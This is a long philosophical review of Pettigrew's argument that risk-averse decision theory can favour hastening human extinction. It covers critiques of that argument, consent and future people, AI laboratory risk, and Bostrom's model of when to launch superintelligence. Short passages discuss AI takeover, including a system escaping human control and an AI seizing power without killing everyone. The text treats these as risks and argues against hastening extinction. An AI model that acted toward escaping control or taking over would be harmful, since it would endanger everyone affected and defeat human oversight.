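A donation to the Happy Future Fund takes 1/10⁵ from extinction's probability, which was 1/100. The other three futures share the 99 per cent that remains, so each of their probabilities rises by a factor of

1 + 10⁻⁵ / 0.99 ≈ 1.0000101

The chance of lasting happiness therefore rises by about one in ten billion, and the chance of lasting misery by about one in a trillion. Multiplying these changes by 10¹⁹ gives about +1.01 billion and −10 million units. The middling future adds another million, for a total gain of about one billion. Donating to the Quiet End Foundation loses about as much.

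For comparison, Pettigrew supposes that the same money would be certain to save a hundred young children from a fatal illness. That would add about 7,000 years of life, at a lower level of well-being. The Happy Future Fund has much higher expected utility.

Now suppose that the donor uses Buchak's rule with R(x) = x¹·⁵.

| Future | Ordinary weight | Contribution | Weight when R(x) = x¹·⁵ | Contribution |
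|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy future | 10⁻⁵ | +100 trillion | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | +0.32 trillion |
| Middling future | 0.99 | +0.1 trillion | 0.985 | +0.1 trillion |
| Extinction | 0.01 | about 0 | 0.015 | about 0 |
| Long miserable future | 10⁻⁷ | −1 trillion | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | −1.5 trillion |
| Total | | +99 trillion | | −1.1 trillion |

The rule raises the 10⁻⁵ probability of lasting happiness to the power 1.5, which gives it a weight less than 1/300 of its probability. Lasting misery gets a weight about one and a half times its probability. As a result, lasting happiness has about a fifth of the weight of lasting misery, even though it is a hundred times as likely.

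So the Happy Future Fund now does harm. Making a long future more likely adds about 4.8 million units from lasting happiness and 1.5 million from the middling future, but subtracts about 15.2 million from lasting misery, for a net loss of nearly 9 million. The Quiet End Foundation produces a net gain of nearly 9 million, and doing nothing ranks between the two.

This result requires less risk aversion than one might expect. A donor with k = 1.5 values an even chance of 100 units at about 35, an 80 per cent chance at about 72 and a 10 per cent chance at about 3. She gives the worse half of an even gamble 1.8 times as much weight as the better half, well below the limit of about five that Buchak has suggested. The model implies that the order of the charities reverses at k ≈ 1.41. A donor with that k would just accept a sure 38 units in place of an even chance of 100.

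### Changes that leave the result standing

Pettigrew chose one in a hundred as a conservative probability of extinction. Forecasters on Metaculus put it at one in fifty in August 2022. He also tried the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six, although that covers existential catastrophes of every kind, not just extinction. If k is at least 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation comes out ahead whatever the probability of extinction.

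The order of the charities also stayed the same when Pettigrew varied the size of the donation's effect from one in ten million to one in a hundred. A bigger donation raises the chances of both happiness and misery more, so it widens the difference between the charities without reversing it.

Counting animals or digital minds does not strengthen the longtermist case for preventing extinction. If doing so multiplies every utility by the same factor, the comparisons don't change. If the extra minds exist only in the long futures, those futures could contain more happiness but also more misery, and the Quiet End Foundation's advantage grows.

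The answer can change if the happy future is more valuable. Art, science and philosophy might have value beyond the pleasure they give. If so, the long happy future contains something good that has no equally bad counterpart in the miserable one. Reading from his graphs, Pettigrew finds that with k = 1.5 the happy future would have to be worth more than 2.5 times as much before the donor switched back to preventing extinction, and with k = 1.6 about eight times as much. Direct calculation gives slightly higher figures, 2.9 and 9.

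In Pettigrew's most revealing test, both charities also spend part of their money on improving the future. For each charity, this multiplies the likelihood of the middling future relative to lasting misery by *n*, and that of the long happy future by 2*n*. With k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund soon becomes the better choice as *n* rises. With k = 1.7, the Quiet End Foundation remains the better choice until *n* is almost 5, and with k = 2 it is still better at *n* = 9. Pettigrew concludes that a donor who uses R(x) = x² would need a very dramatic shift towards improving the future before preventing extinction became the better choice.

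### How likely lasting misery has to be

None of these tests lowers the probability of misery on its own. An online critic asked what would happen if that probability were a thousand or a million times smaller. Pettigrew answered that the result is reasonably sensitive to this change, but that a more risk-averse donor would still prefer extinction at lower probabilities of misery.

The table shows how that trade-off works. Its figures were calculated from Pettigrew's model, but he did not publish them. The chance of lasting happiness stays at 1 in 100,000, and any probability taken from misery goes to the middling future.

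| Chance of lasting misery | Hastening extinction wins when k is above | Sure amount worth an even chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1.20 | 44 |
| 1 in 10 million (Pettigrew's figure) | 1.41 | 38 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.94 | 26 |
| 1 in 200 million | 69 | practically nothing |
| 1 in 1 billion | 229 | practically nothing |

Nobody is so cautious that they would prefer a guaranteed 11 to a 99 per cent chance of 100, as a donor with k = 229 would. If Buchak's limit of five to one is about right, k cannot reasonably exceed 2.6. Hastening extinction then ranks above preventing it only if the probability of lasting misery is at least about one in 100 million. Cutting that probability a little more than tenfold, rather than the thousandfold the critic asked about, is therefore enough to make preventing extinction rank higher.

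The middling future causes the sudden jump. Once k is near 2, the donor gives the long happy future so little weight that she is mainly comparing the middling future with the miserable one. Preventing extinction makes both more likely. At a probability of one in a billion, the harm from the extra chance of misery is about a tenth of the benefit from the extra chance of a middling future. More caution increases the harm and the benefit by nearly the same proportion, so it barely affects the comparison until it becomes absurdly extreme. Pettigrew is right that there is a trade-off, but over the range the critic asked about, no reasonable amount of caution could make up for the lower probability.

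The same limit appears in his test of donations that improve the future. With k = 2, the order switches back just before *n* reaches 10, so his example of *n* = 9 was close to the switching point. At that point, misery is about a tenth as likely as before, a large relative change that moves less than one ten-millionth of the total probability.

It also weakens a claim in the published version about imprecise probabilities. Someone unsure of the exact odds can use a set of probability assignments, and on the usual theories, one option is better than another if it is better under every assignment in the set. Pettigrew argues that the Quiet End Foundation is the better choice under a wide range of assignments. But it would not be better under every assignment if the set included both one in ten million and one in a billion as the probability of lasting misery, and it is hard to see what evidence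 could rule out either figure.

The critic doubted that a long miserable future was possible. He or she argued that people could escape it by suicide unless their rulers had total control, and that such rulers could just as easily keep their subjects blissful. Pettigrew replied that people often go on living when their lives are no longer worth living, because they hope for better, feel obliged to others or have a strong instinct to survive. This answers the point about suicide but doesn't explain why rulers with total control would choose misery, though indifferent rulers might do so if keeping people happy took more resources.

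### The value of a middling future

The middling future has almost all the probability, so its value matters as much as the chance of misery. Suppose it lasts the full billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time. Spreading 10¹¹ units over 10¹⁹ years of life gives 10⁻⁸ units per year. An average year of life in that future is then worth about a third of a second of life in the best one.

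That could be right if happy and miserable lives almost exactly cancel out, but it is a very low value for a future that Pettigrew describes as "good-but-not-great". If the middling future were worth 10¹³, a millionth of the best one, k would again have to exceed 229 for hastening extinction to be the better choice. Pettigrew raises the middling future's value only when he adds animals or digital minds, which also changes the values of the long happy and long miserable futures.

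### Caution about very small chances

Pettigrew also gives lasting happiness a very low probability. If lasting misery remains a hundred times less likely than lasting happiness, a donor with k = 1.5 favours hastening extinction only when the probability of lasting happiness is below about one in 10,000. With k = 2, the threshold is about one in 100. If the probability of lasting happiness were one in two, a donor would favour hastening extinction only with k above 7.7.

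Many people who worry about AI expect it to determine the long-run future fairly soon, and they think a very good outcome is far more likely than one in 100,000. If lasting happiness had a 3 per cent chance, a donor with k = 1.5 would still want to prevent extinction unless lasting misery were at least a sixth as likely. Some people do think misery is that likely, but their conclusion would depend on a much darker forecast than the one in Pettigrew's model, and critics could start by disputing that forecast.

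The risk function raises a similar problem. All of Pettigrew's calculations use a power of x, and such functions discount tiny chances very heavily. The function R(x) = ½x + ½x² is also risk-averse and meets all of Buchak's conditions. A donor who uses it values an even chance of 100 at 37.5 and an 80 per cent chance of 100 at 72, almost the same as a donor with R(x) = x¹·⁵. Both donors give lasting misery a weight of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

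But she gives lasting happiness a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁶, about 160 times the weight the other donor gives it. By her calculation, the Happy Future Fund produces a gain of about 490 million units, while the other donor calculates a loss of nearly 9 million. The two would make almost identical choices about ordinary bets and insurance, yet they disagree about whether humanity should survive. So observing how cautious people are in everyday life cannot settle which function is right for chances of one in 100,000.

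### Does the conclusion discredit the rule?

The online critic expected ordinary people to call it insane to destroy the world to avoid a one in ten million risk of dystopia when a wonderful future was far more likely. He argued that this is a particular problem for Buchak's rule, because its main attraction is that it fits the cautious choices ordinary people make. If the rule leads from those choices to destroying the world, it conflicts with the judgments it was supposed to fit.

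Pettigrew replied that expected utility has the same problem with the far future. On his utilities, raising the chance of a long happy future by one in a hundred billion is worth 100 million excellent years. A million full lives add up to about 70 million years, so expected utility ranks the small increase above saving a million people. Most people would rather save the million. He added that ordinary people may balk at hastening extinction because they don't measure goodness by pleasure and pain alone. If so, their reaction is not evidence against Buchak's rule.

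Neither reply fully succeeds. The critic pointed out that there are arguments for expected utility besides its fit with intuitions. He also noted that a person needn't be a hedonist to think the worst futures are as bad as the best ones are good. It is hard to imagine anyone rejecting the proposal because they think a billion years of universal suffering wouldn't be so bad.

Philosophers disputed the rule long before anyone applied it to extinction, and Pettigrew was among its opponents. He argued that only people who maximise expected utility are rational, and Buchak (2020) defends the rule against that argument in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. Pettigrew's extinction paper takes the rule as a premise, so a reader who finds the paper's conclusion absurd can reject the rule and accept his earlier view instead.

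Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, describe another strange consequence. In their example, there are two planets, ours and a neighbour where civilisation has not yet arisen. If nobody intervenes, there is a 70 per cent chance that both will become utopias and a 30 per cent chance that both will become dystopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and a dead planet 0. With R(x) = x², the gamble on one planet is worth 0.49 × 100 − 0.51 × 100 = −2, so a risk-averse humanity would prefer both planets to be dead.

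Humanity can end itself now, or wait and see whether it can reach the other planet and prevent civilisation from arising there. The technology has an even chance of working. Waiting seems better, since it offers some chance of stopping a gamble that humanity considers unacceptable, and our own planet ends up dead either way. But Buchak's rule gives

- extinction now: −2
- extinction later: (1 − 0.85²) × (−100) + 0.35² × 100 = −27.75 + 12.25 = −15.5

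Waiting halves the chance of utopia on the other planet from 70 to 35 per cent, which cuts its weight from 0.49 to about 0.12. It also halves the chance of dystopia, but dystopia's weight falls only from 0.51 to about 0.28. The new middle outcome takes more weight from utopia than from dystopia, so the chance to prevent the gamble makes the prospect look worse.

Longtermists often argue for delaying extinction because later generations will know more and be able to do more. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that someone who follows Buchak's rule may have to reject that argument. They leave open whether this is a good enough reason to abandon the rule. A person who simply wants to reduce suffering does not have to reject the argument, and would keep humanity alive long enough to help the other planet.

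A reader who dislikes both results could keep the general rule but replace the power function. With R(x) = ½x + ½x², the gamble on one planet has a positive value, so the puzzle about waiting does not arise at those odds. It would return at less favourable odds, so changing the function removes the case for hastening extinction in Pettigrew's model more reliably than it removes this puzzle.

### Value in survival itself

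The reasons considered so far for wanting humanity to last involve only pleasure and pain. Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, lists others that philosophers have proposed. The last generation might suffer, die early or despair at knowing that everything ends with them. Extinction would also destroy cultural artefacts that may deserve preservation for their own sake. Johann Frick has argued that humanity itself has "final" value, which does not depend on its usefulness for anything else.

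Pettigrew accepts that the value of humanity's survival in itself could reverse the donor's choice if it were large enough, but he doubts that survival is good however people live. He thinks we value humanity because people can love and care for each other, make art and discover things. In the long miserable future they never do these things, and because that future includes all of history, there is no later time when they might. If human cruelty causes the misery, the future may be even worse than the pain alone would make it.

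Pettigrew gives a similar answer to people who appeal to preferences. Nearly everyone wants humanity to continue in a form that is good on balance, and lasting misery would frustrate that wish. He also considers duties to the dead. Past generations worked and sacrificed on the understanding that people would come after them, and those who benefit may owe it to them not to end the species. But Pettigrew thinks those generations wanted a future they would have considered good, so the duty does not forbid ending humanity to prevent universal misery.

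These replies are convincing about the long miserable future, but they do not apply to the middling one, where people love each other, make art and discover things, and where past generations would probably see much of what they hoped for. In Pettigrew's model the middling future has a probability of about 99 per cent, so adding even a small bonus for survival to its value has a large effect on the comparison. With k = 1.5, a bonus of 6 × 10¹¹ units is enough to make preventing extinction the better choice. That is the value of sixty years of excellent life for ten billion people, and less than a ten-millionth of the value of the long happy future. A bonus of 10¹² units, or a century of such life for the same number of people, is enough for any k below about 9.

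Someone who agrees with Pettigrew that only pleasure and pain matter will add no value for human survival itself. Anyone else needs to add only a little, provided they add it to the model's most likely future.

### Reducing misery directly

Both of Pettigrew's charities try to change the probability of extinction, and they change the probability of misery only as a side effect. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh object that a donor who fears misery could work on its causes instead, for example by trying to prevent permanent totalitarian rule or to end factory farming, war and poverty.

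They also show that, for a given reduction in the risk of lasting misery, making middling and happy futures more likely is better than making extinction more likely, whatever the donor's attitude to risk. Suppose two projects each cut the chance of lasting misery by the same amount, but the first raises the chance of extinction by that amount and the second raises the chance of middling and happy futures instead. Any donor who ranks those futures above extinction should choose the second. Work against tyranny or poverty can also help people alive today, and support for it is easier to find.

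In Pettigrew's model, the Quiet End Foundation adds one in 100,000 to the probability of extinction, which reduces the chance of lasting misery by only one in a trillion and also gives up some chance of the good futures. With k = 1.5, a project that left the risk of extinction alone and cut the chance of misery by 0.6 in a trillion would therefore be just as good. The total risk of misery is one in ten million, so the project would have to remove about six millionths of it. A large donation seems more likely to achieve that than to raise the probability of human extinction by one in 100,000.

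A defender of the Quiet End Foundation might answer that tyranny and cruelty can always return, whereas extinction is permanent, and that a billion years is a long time to keep every cause of lasting misery under control. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept that extinction sooner could be better than extinction later if a donor had that choice, but they deny that she does.

A peaceful and painless extinction would need everyone to stop having children. Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, concedes that his campaign would need complete compliance and no accidents. The methods that might work are violent: burning fossil fuels fast enough to cause a climate catastrophe, building nuclear and biological weapons for a future war, or rushing towards dangerous AI. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that each would also raise the chance of lasting misery. Survivors would live in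 a hotter world without fuel reserves, wars would make cooperation harder, and an advanced AI might take power from humanity without killing everyone.

On Pettigrew's numbers, even a tiny risk of such failures cancels the benefit of hastening extinction. With k = 1.5, the benefit disappears if the attempt adds more than one chance of lasting misery for every 17 million chances of extinction. Redwood Research guessed that an AI takeover would leave some people alive about three times in four. If even a very small fraction of those futures with survivors were miserable, a donor who tried to end humanity through AI would make the outcome she considers worst more likely.

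## Deciding for future people: whose attitude to risk counts

Under Pettigrew's model, donors with different attitudes to risk should make opposite choices, so a risk-neutral donor can accept all its numbers and still give to the Happy Future Fund. But he also argues that, because her donation affects other people, perhaps a great many, she should choose by their attitudes to risk as well as her own.

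Pettigrew gives the example of eight hikers roped together on a snow-covered peak. Their guide reaches a section where the rope no longer protects anyone. If she falls, all eight will fall and be seriously injured. Once she starts up it, climbing back down is nearly impossible. The weather is changing, so she must decide before she can consult the others. She has climbed with them for years, and they all agree on how good the summit would be, how bad the injuries would be and how likely a fall is. But three are cautious enough to want to turn back, while the other five want to go on. Pettigrew thinks she should lead everyone down.

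A majority of the hikers would vote to go on. He infers that when a choice may seriously harm people, the more risk-averse among them should count for more. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the summit is worth 100, turning back 70 and a fall 0, and the chance of a fall is 20 per cent. The five risk-neutral hikers value the climb at 80, and the three cautious ones, with R(x) = x², value it at 64. If all eight count equally, the average is 74, so the group should go on. Turning back wins only if each cautious hiker counts more than about 2.8 times as much as each of the others.

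### Buchak's reason for defaulting to caution

Buchak published a principle for such cases in 2017, though it covers choices made for only one other person. Under her Risk Principle, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it. If we don't, we should assume the most risk-averse attitude that a reasonable person could have. She puts the limit of reasonable risk aversion at roughly the five-to-one weighting mentioned earlier.

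*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) retells Buchak's example of an acquaintance who has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat cures a spasm completely but makes a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice leaves mild pain from a pulled muscle and moderate pain from a spasm. Buchak thinks we should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. Suppose no pain scores 10, mild pain 7, moderate pain 4 and intense pain 0. A risk-neutral helper would use heat if the chance of a spasm were above 54 per cent, while a helper at Buchak's limit, with k of about 2.6, would use it only above 71 per cent.

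In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) argues that when we choose for other people, we shouldn't simply use the attitude to risk that most people have. Buchak describes two goals that everyone has to trade off, making sure things don't go too badly and keeping a chance that they go very well. No argument shows that one matters more, so we can't tell a cautious person that she is making a mistake. When we choose for her, Buchak thinks we should do what nobody could fault us for. If most people like chocolate ice cream, that is a reason to buy chocolate for an acquaintance, even though a sizeable minority would rather have vanilla. But the fact that most people would take a gamble is not enough reason to take it for her if a sizeable minority would refuse it.

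Buchak applies this to the people who will live with the effects of climate policy, mainly over the next two centuries or so. We don't know their attitudes to risk, so she concludes that policy should give a lot of weight to the worse outcomes and some to the better ones. Pettigrew extends the argument from two centuries to a billion years.

### Pettigrew's amendments

Pettigrew thinks Buchak's Risk Principle contains some truth but is too strong. It would require us to refuse a gamble on an acquaintance's behalf even if there were only a one in a million chance that she would refuse it herself. He would use whatever evidence we have about her attitude to risk, and then lean towards the cautious possibilities. Even if she turned out to be that one person in a million, he doubts that she could reasonably blame us for taking the gamble.

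He makes a similar change for groups. A reasonable person can be so cautious that she thinks the dangers of nuclear power outweigh its benefits. Her view gets extra weight, but a government may still build nuclear power stations if the vast majority disagree with her.

He also limits the principle to choices that might cause harm. Someone choosing a holiday for himself and a cautious friend knows that Budapest will be very good, and that Bucharest will be either good or wonderful. Choosing Bucharest is not wrong, since the worst that can happen is a good holiday.

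Each of the four futures in Pettigrew's model contains different people, and his last amendment accounts for this. He would combine the attitudes to risk within each possible population, then combine the results across populations, taking account of how likely each population is and again giving extra weight to cautious attitudes. He says that if we would refuse a gamble on behalf of each population separately, we should also refuse it when we don't know which one will exist.

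Pettigrew cites studies that found most people are risk-averse, and he expects that to continue. The combined attitude might therefore be cautious enough to favour the Quiet End Foundation. If so, the advice to hasten extinction applies to every donor, even one who is risk-neutral or enjoys risk, because the calculation no longer uses her own attitude. Pettigrew claims only to have made this plausible.

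It is less plausible than it looks. He leaves the method of combining attitudes open, but suggests a weighted average of people's risk functions as an illustration:

R_G = λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + … + λₙRₙ

The weights λ add up to 1 and are larger for more cautious people. Under Buchak's rule, an option's value to the group is then the average of its values to the individuals, weighted by λ. In Pettigrew's model, a risk-neutral person expects a gain from the Happy Future Fund more than a hundred times as large as the loss that someone with k = 1.5 expects, so a few risk-neutral people can outweigh everyone else.

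Pettigrew did not publish this calculation, but on his figures the group should prevent extinction if risk-neutral people get 0.9 per cent of the total weight and everyone else has k = 1.5. If everyone else is at Buchak's limit, 2.4 per cent is enough. Suppose one person in ten is risk-neutral and the rest have k = 1.5. For the group to favour hastening extinction, each cautious person would have to count more than twelve times as much as each risk-neutral one, compared with nearly three times in the example of the hikers.

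His conclusion could still hold if we averaged the exponents instead of the functions. If half the population had k = 1 and half had k = 2, the average exponent would be 1.5, and the Quiet End Foundation would win again. But then the fate of humanity depends on which we average, and the story of the hikers doesn't help us choose.

### Ann and Bob

Pettigrew's approach can violate the *ex ante* Pareto principle, which forbids choosing one option when everyone affected prefers another. "Ex ante" means that people judge the options before they know how things will turn out. The principle seems like a minimal requirement for respecting people's preferences.

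In his example, Ann is risk-neutral and Bob is slightly risk-averse, with R(x) = x¹·⁴. Someone has to decide which of them will face a gamble on a fair coin.

| Choice | Person | Heads | Tails | Value to that person beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets the gamble | Ann | 12 | −8 | 2 |
| | Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Total | 12 | −8 | |
| Bob gets the gamble | Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Bob | 12 | −8 | −0.42 |
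| | Total | 13 | −7 | |

Bob values the gamble at −0.42 (−8 + 20 × 0.5¹·⁴), so he would rather have nothing. Ann prefers the gamble, which averages 2, to a certain 1. Both therefore want Ann to have it. But the total is one unit higher if Bob has it, whichever way the coin lands, so anyone who applies Buchak's rule to the total must give it to Bob.

Pettigrew replies that this problem isn't specific to his proposal. Any plausible rule for maximising total welfare, including expected utility, would give Bob the gamble, because doing so guarantees a higher total. He blames the conflict on Ann and Bob's different attitudes to risk, and adds that we can't call those attitudes irrational just because they lead to conflicts like this one.

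Pettigrew's defence of the choice is sound, but his diagnosis was wrong. Nebel had already shown in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) that Buchak's approach can override the unanimous preferences of rational people and guarantee a worse distribution. After reading Pettigrew's paper, Nebel pointed out that this can happen even if everyone has the same attitude to risk, unless that attitude is risk-neutral. Pettigrew accepted the correction.

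In Mogensen's example, two people, both with R(x) = x², can either have 5 units each or toss a coin to decide which of them gets 11 and which gets nothing. Each gives the one-half chance of 11 a weight of a quarter and so values the toss at 2.75. Both therefore prefer the certain 5, even though the toss guarantees a total of 11 instead of 10.

Someone who cares about equality could answer that 11 and 0 is a worse outcome than 5 and 5, even though its total is higher. A second case, based on the Allais tickets, avoids this reply. Ann and Bob now both have R(x) = x².

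| Policy | Person | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Ann | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| | Bob | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| South | Ann | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| | Bob | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Both prefer North, Ann for its certainty and Bob for its larger prize. Yet for every ticket the two policies produce the same pair of payoffs and differ at most in who gets which. If every payoff under South rises by 0.005, Ann and Bob still both prefer North, even though for every ticket the better-off person under South now gets slightly more than the better-off person under North, and the worse-off person under South gets slightly more than the worse-off person under North.

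No such conflict could arise if everyone were risk-neutral and agreed on the probabilities, because the sum of each person's expected welfare equals the expected total. Mogensen notes that disagreement about probabilities can also cause a conflict. People disagree widely about how likely AI is to end in catastrophe, so a policy that maximises total welfare could override everyone's wishes even if nobody were risk-averse.

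### What respect for attitudes requires

Mogensen accepts that a person whose only aim is the highest total should give Bob the gamble. But he objects that she can't then claim to be respecting anyone's attitude to risk. The reason for caring about other people's attitudes was that we should be able to justify our choice to each of them. In the example, giving Ann the gamble is the only choice we can justify to both people.

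Mogensen traces the problem to the order of the calculation. Pettigrew combines everyone's attitudes into one risk function and applies it to the total welfare in each outcome. In the version of his paper published in 2024, Mogensen argues that respect requires evaluating each person's prospects with that person's own risk function, then combining the results. Adding the results gives 2 if Ann has the gamble and 0.58 if Bob has it, which matches both their attitudes to risk.

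But it will sometimes choose an option that is certain to produce a lower total. A consequentialist judges actions only by how good their outcomes are, and so cannot accept that choice. Pettigrew aimed his argument at people who want to maximise total welfare, but the principle he relies on makes most sense to people without that goal.

Alejandro Ortega reached a similar conclusion starting from utilitarianism. He imagines a utilitarian who can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. A friend with different moral views argues against it, but she is unconvinced and diverts the trolley. Ortega argues that if she need not defer to her friend's moral views, she need not defer to other people's attitudes to risk either, except where ignoring them would upset people enough to affect total wellbeing. On this view, a risk-neutral utilitarian leading the hikers could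 keep climbing.

Pettigrew answered that the two cases differ. There may be a fact about which moral view is right, so the utilitarian can think her friend is wrong, whereas an attitude to risk is more like a preference. He still thinks she should take other people's attitudes into account, but he conceded that her position is consistent and said he did not know how to settle the question. The concession matters because a risk-neutral utilitarian who takes that position has no reason to hasten extinction.

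Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that anyone, utilitarian or not, should take account of other people's attitudes to risk. On Buchak's account, a person's attitude to risk is her own judgement about how to pursue her goals. If it is only that, someone else promoting her interests has little reason to adopt it, unless he is her legal proxy or elected representative. If it does reflect her interests, then North would be better than South for both Ann and Bob, even though the two policies produce the same pattern of benefits and an impartial policymaker should be indifferent between them. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think it more promising to deny that attitudes to risk reflect people's interests.

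They also see no principled reason to favour caution. A bold hiker who misses the summit can complain too, and we could give equal weight to all reasonable attitudes to risk. Buchak concedes that the asymmetry rests on intuitions about particular cases.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain those intuitions in terms of consent. The leader should turn back because going on would expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. Surgeons may perform a risky operation that is beneficial on average if the patient consents, even if nobody has measured the patient's attitude to risk. It is fine to give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, because losing a raffle harms nobody. Pettigrew had to add his restriction to harmful choices to get cases like the raffle right, but a rule against harming people without their consent gets them right without an added restriction. Kowalczyk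 and Venkatesh don't claim that we have such a duty, only that it explains the intuitions better.

### People who may never exist

Many choices affect which people will exist. A policy that changes when people meet or have children causes different children to be born. A future person with a hard life may exist only because of the policy that made her life hard, so she can't say that another policy would have been better for her. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that a choice can also change which attitudes to risk future people have.

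One of their examples is a woman who can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her stable thirties. The earlier child would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. The later child would be certain to have a satisfactory life, and would grow up to love risk. Suppose the three lives are worth 100, −100 and 20. With the earlier child's R(x) = x², the gamble is worth −50, so the woman should wait. With the later child's R(x) = √x, it is worth about 41, so she should not wait. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have made the other choice.

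A natural fix is to judge each option only by the attitudes of the people who would exist under it. In another of their examples, a woman's child will have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life wherever the woman lives. A child in the suburbs would grow up cautious and have a slightly better life, whether happy or unhappy, than a child in the city centre, who would grow up bold. With the same numbers as before and one extra unit for the suburbs, the suburban child's prospects are worth −49 by her own attitude and the city child's are worth 41 by his. Under this rule, the woman must therefore move to the city, although the suburbs offer the same odds of slightly better lives.

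Pettigrew could reply that almost every future population will be cautious, so the puzzles will seldom arise. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that every possible population would be cautious, and think the puzzles arise even if populations differ only in how cautious they are.

Mogensen's method also runs into trouble here. It requires a value for each person's prospects, but someone who exists in only some of the possible outcomes has no level of welfare in the others. He considers three ways out:

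- We could count only people who are certain to exist. He finds this acceptable in principle, but it makes respect for attitudes to risk nearly irrelevant to the distant future.
- We could give non-existence a welfare level of zero. Some philosophers do this, but he finds it as incredible as giving non-existent people a height or a weight.
- We could work out people's prospects on the assumption that their population exists, and then apply Buchak's rule to the possible populations.

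An example that he credits to Tim Williamson counts against the last of these. Suppose everyone has R(x) = x², and three equally likely outcomes contain different groups of people, with total welfare of 4, 10 and 10. The prospect is worth 4 + (4/9) × 6, or about 6.7. Now suppose one more person exists in the third outcome, with a life worth living and welfare of 1. The second and third outcomes then contain the same three people, so the method treats them as one uncertain event. Two of the three have an even chance of 10 or nothing, worth 2.5 to each, and the extra person has an even chance of 0 or 1, worth 0.25. The event is therefore worth only 5.25, and the value of the whole prospect falls to about 4.6, even though the change added a good life and took nothing from anyone.

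Mogensen concludes that no known method both respects attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and gives acceptable results when it varies. Buchak's default to caution therefore lacks a clear basis in decisions about the distant future. A risk-averse donor may still choose by her own attitude to risk, as in Pettigrew's original argument, but she can't claim to do so out of respect for future people.

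### AI risks that nobody agreed to take

The head of an AI laboratory is in some ways like the leader on the mountain. If she releases a system that escapes human control, everyone suffers the consequences with her, and most of them never agreed to take the risk. Johanna Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) lists the possible answers to whose attitude to risk should guide such a decision. The head of the laboratory might be free to use any rational attitude, including her own. Morality might require one particular attitude. Or she might have to defer to the people affected.

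Buchak's answer matters more for AI than for most technologies. She observes that differences in attitude to risk affect choices most when the stakes are large and the gamble happens only once. In her example, someone with R(x) = x² values one toss for $10 or nothing at $2.50, so they would rather have a certain $4. But they value a series of eight tosses at just over $32, so they would choose the series over eight payments of $4. A country that builds many nuclear power stations faces something more like the series. Losing control of a superintelligence could happen only once, so cautious and bold people would go on disagreeing about whether to risk it. Pettigrew's comparison with nuclear power is therefore less reassuring for AI developers than it first seems.

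If Kowalczyk and Venkatesh are right, an elected government has some reason to adopt its citizens' attitude to risk, because it represents them. But it doesn't represent the rest of the world, which would share the consequences. A company represents none of these people, so it has little reason to copy their attitudes. It also doesn't have their permission to gamble with their lives. If there is a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent, it applies to the company whether the public is cautious or bold.

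That duty also forbids the Quiet End Foundation's work, at least if its methods would harm people without their consent. Pettigrew's reasoning and the argument from consent can both start from the example of the mountain guide, but they lead to opposite conclusions about extinction.

But consent cannot settle every AI decision. The leader of the hikers has a safe way down, but a laboratory that stops may leave the lead to a less careful rival, and nobody has consented to that risk either. A rule against imposing any serious risk without consent would then forbid both stopping and going on. Decision-makers would still have to compare how likely and how bad the harms are, as in the break-even rule for caution and competition.

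The difficulty Mogensen raises about possible people hardly affects people who are already alive. Their existence doesn't depend on next year's AI policy, so we can evaluate the policy for each of them using their own attitude to risk. For most of them, the end of humanity would mean their own early death. Respecting their caution therefore means trying to prevent extinction, unless they fear something worse than death from AI.

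Future people have no such protection. If AI shapes how they grow up, its developers could influence their attitude to risk. A generation raised to welcome risk might then approve of the gamble that produced it. The example of the city and the suburbs suggests that this approval should count for very little.

Buchak (2026) has since argued, in a July conference talk, that taking a risk for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens between people. Her earlier work on distribution gives extra weight to the interests of the worse off. On that view, a laboratory has to consider who would gain from its gamble as well as the odds of success. A gamble that endangers everyone but mainly benefits investors is harder to justify than one with the same odds that mainly benefits the worst off.

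## When to launch superintelligence: Bostrom's model for people now alive

Without major advances in medicine, everyone now alive will die, most within a few decades. The average person would lose about 40 years of life if an AI killed everybody tomorrow, but might gain more than a thousand if an AI cured ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for a chance of such long lives, and how long people should wait for that risk to fall.

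Nick Bostrom is a philosopher whose earlier work on human extinction helped found longtermism. In this working paper, he adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist regardless of the choice. In practice, he counts only people now alive.

Bostrom's abstract, which Marginal Revolution quoted in February in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", whereas some writers compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom imagines a patient with severe heart disease who can expect to live for several more months. An operation might kill her or give her many healthy years. She could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but she might die first. He argues that humanity is in a similar position, because about 170,000 people die every day and doing without superintelligence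 would not save them.

### Launching now or never

The first version of the model has only two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. This implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years.

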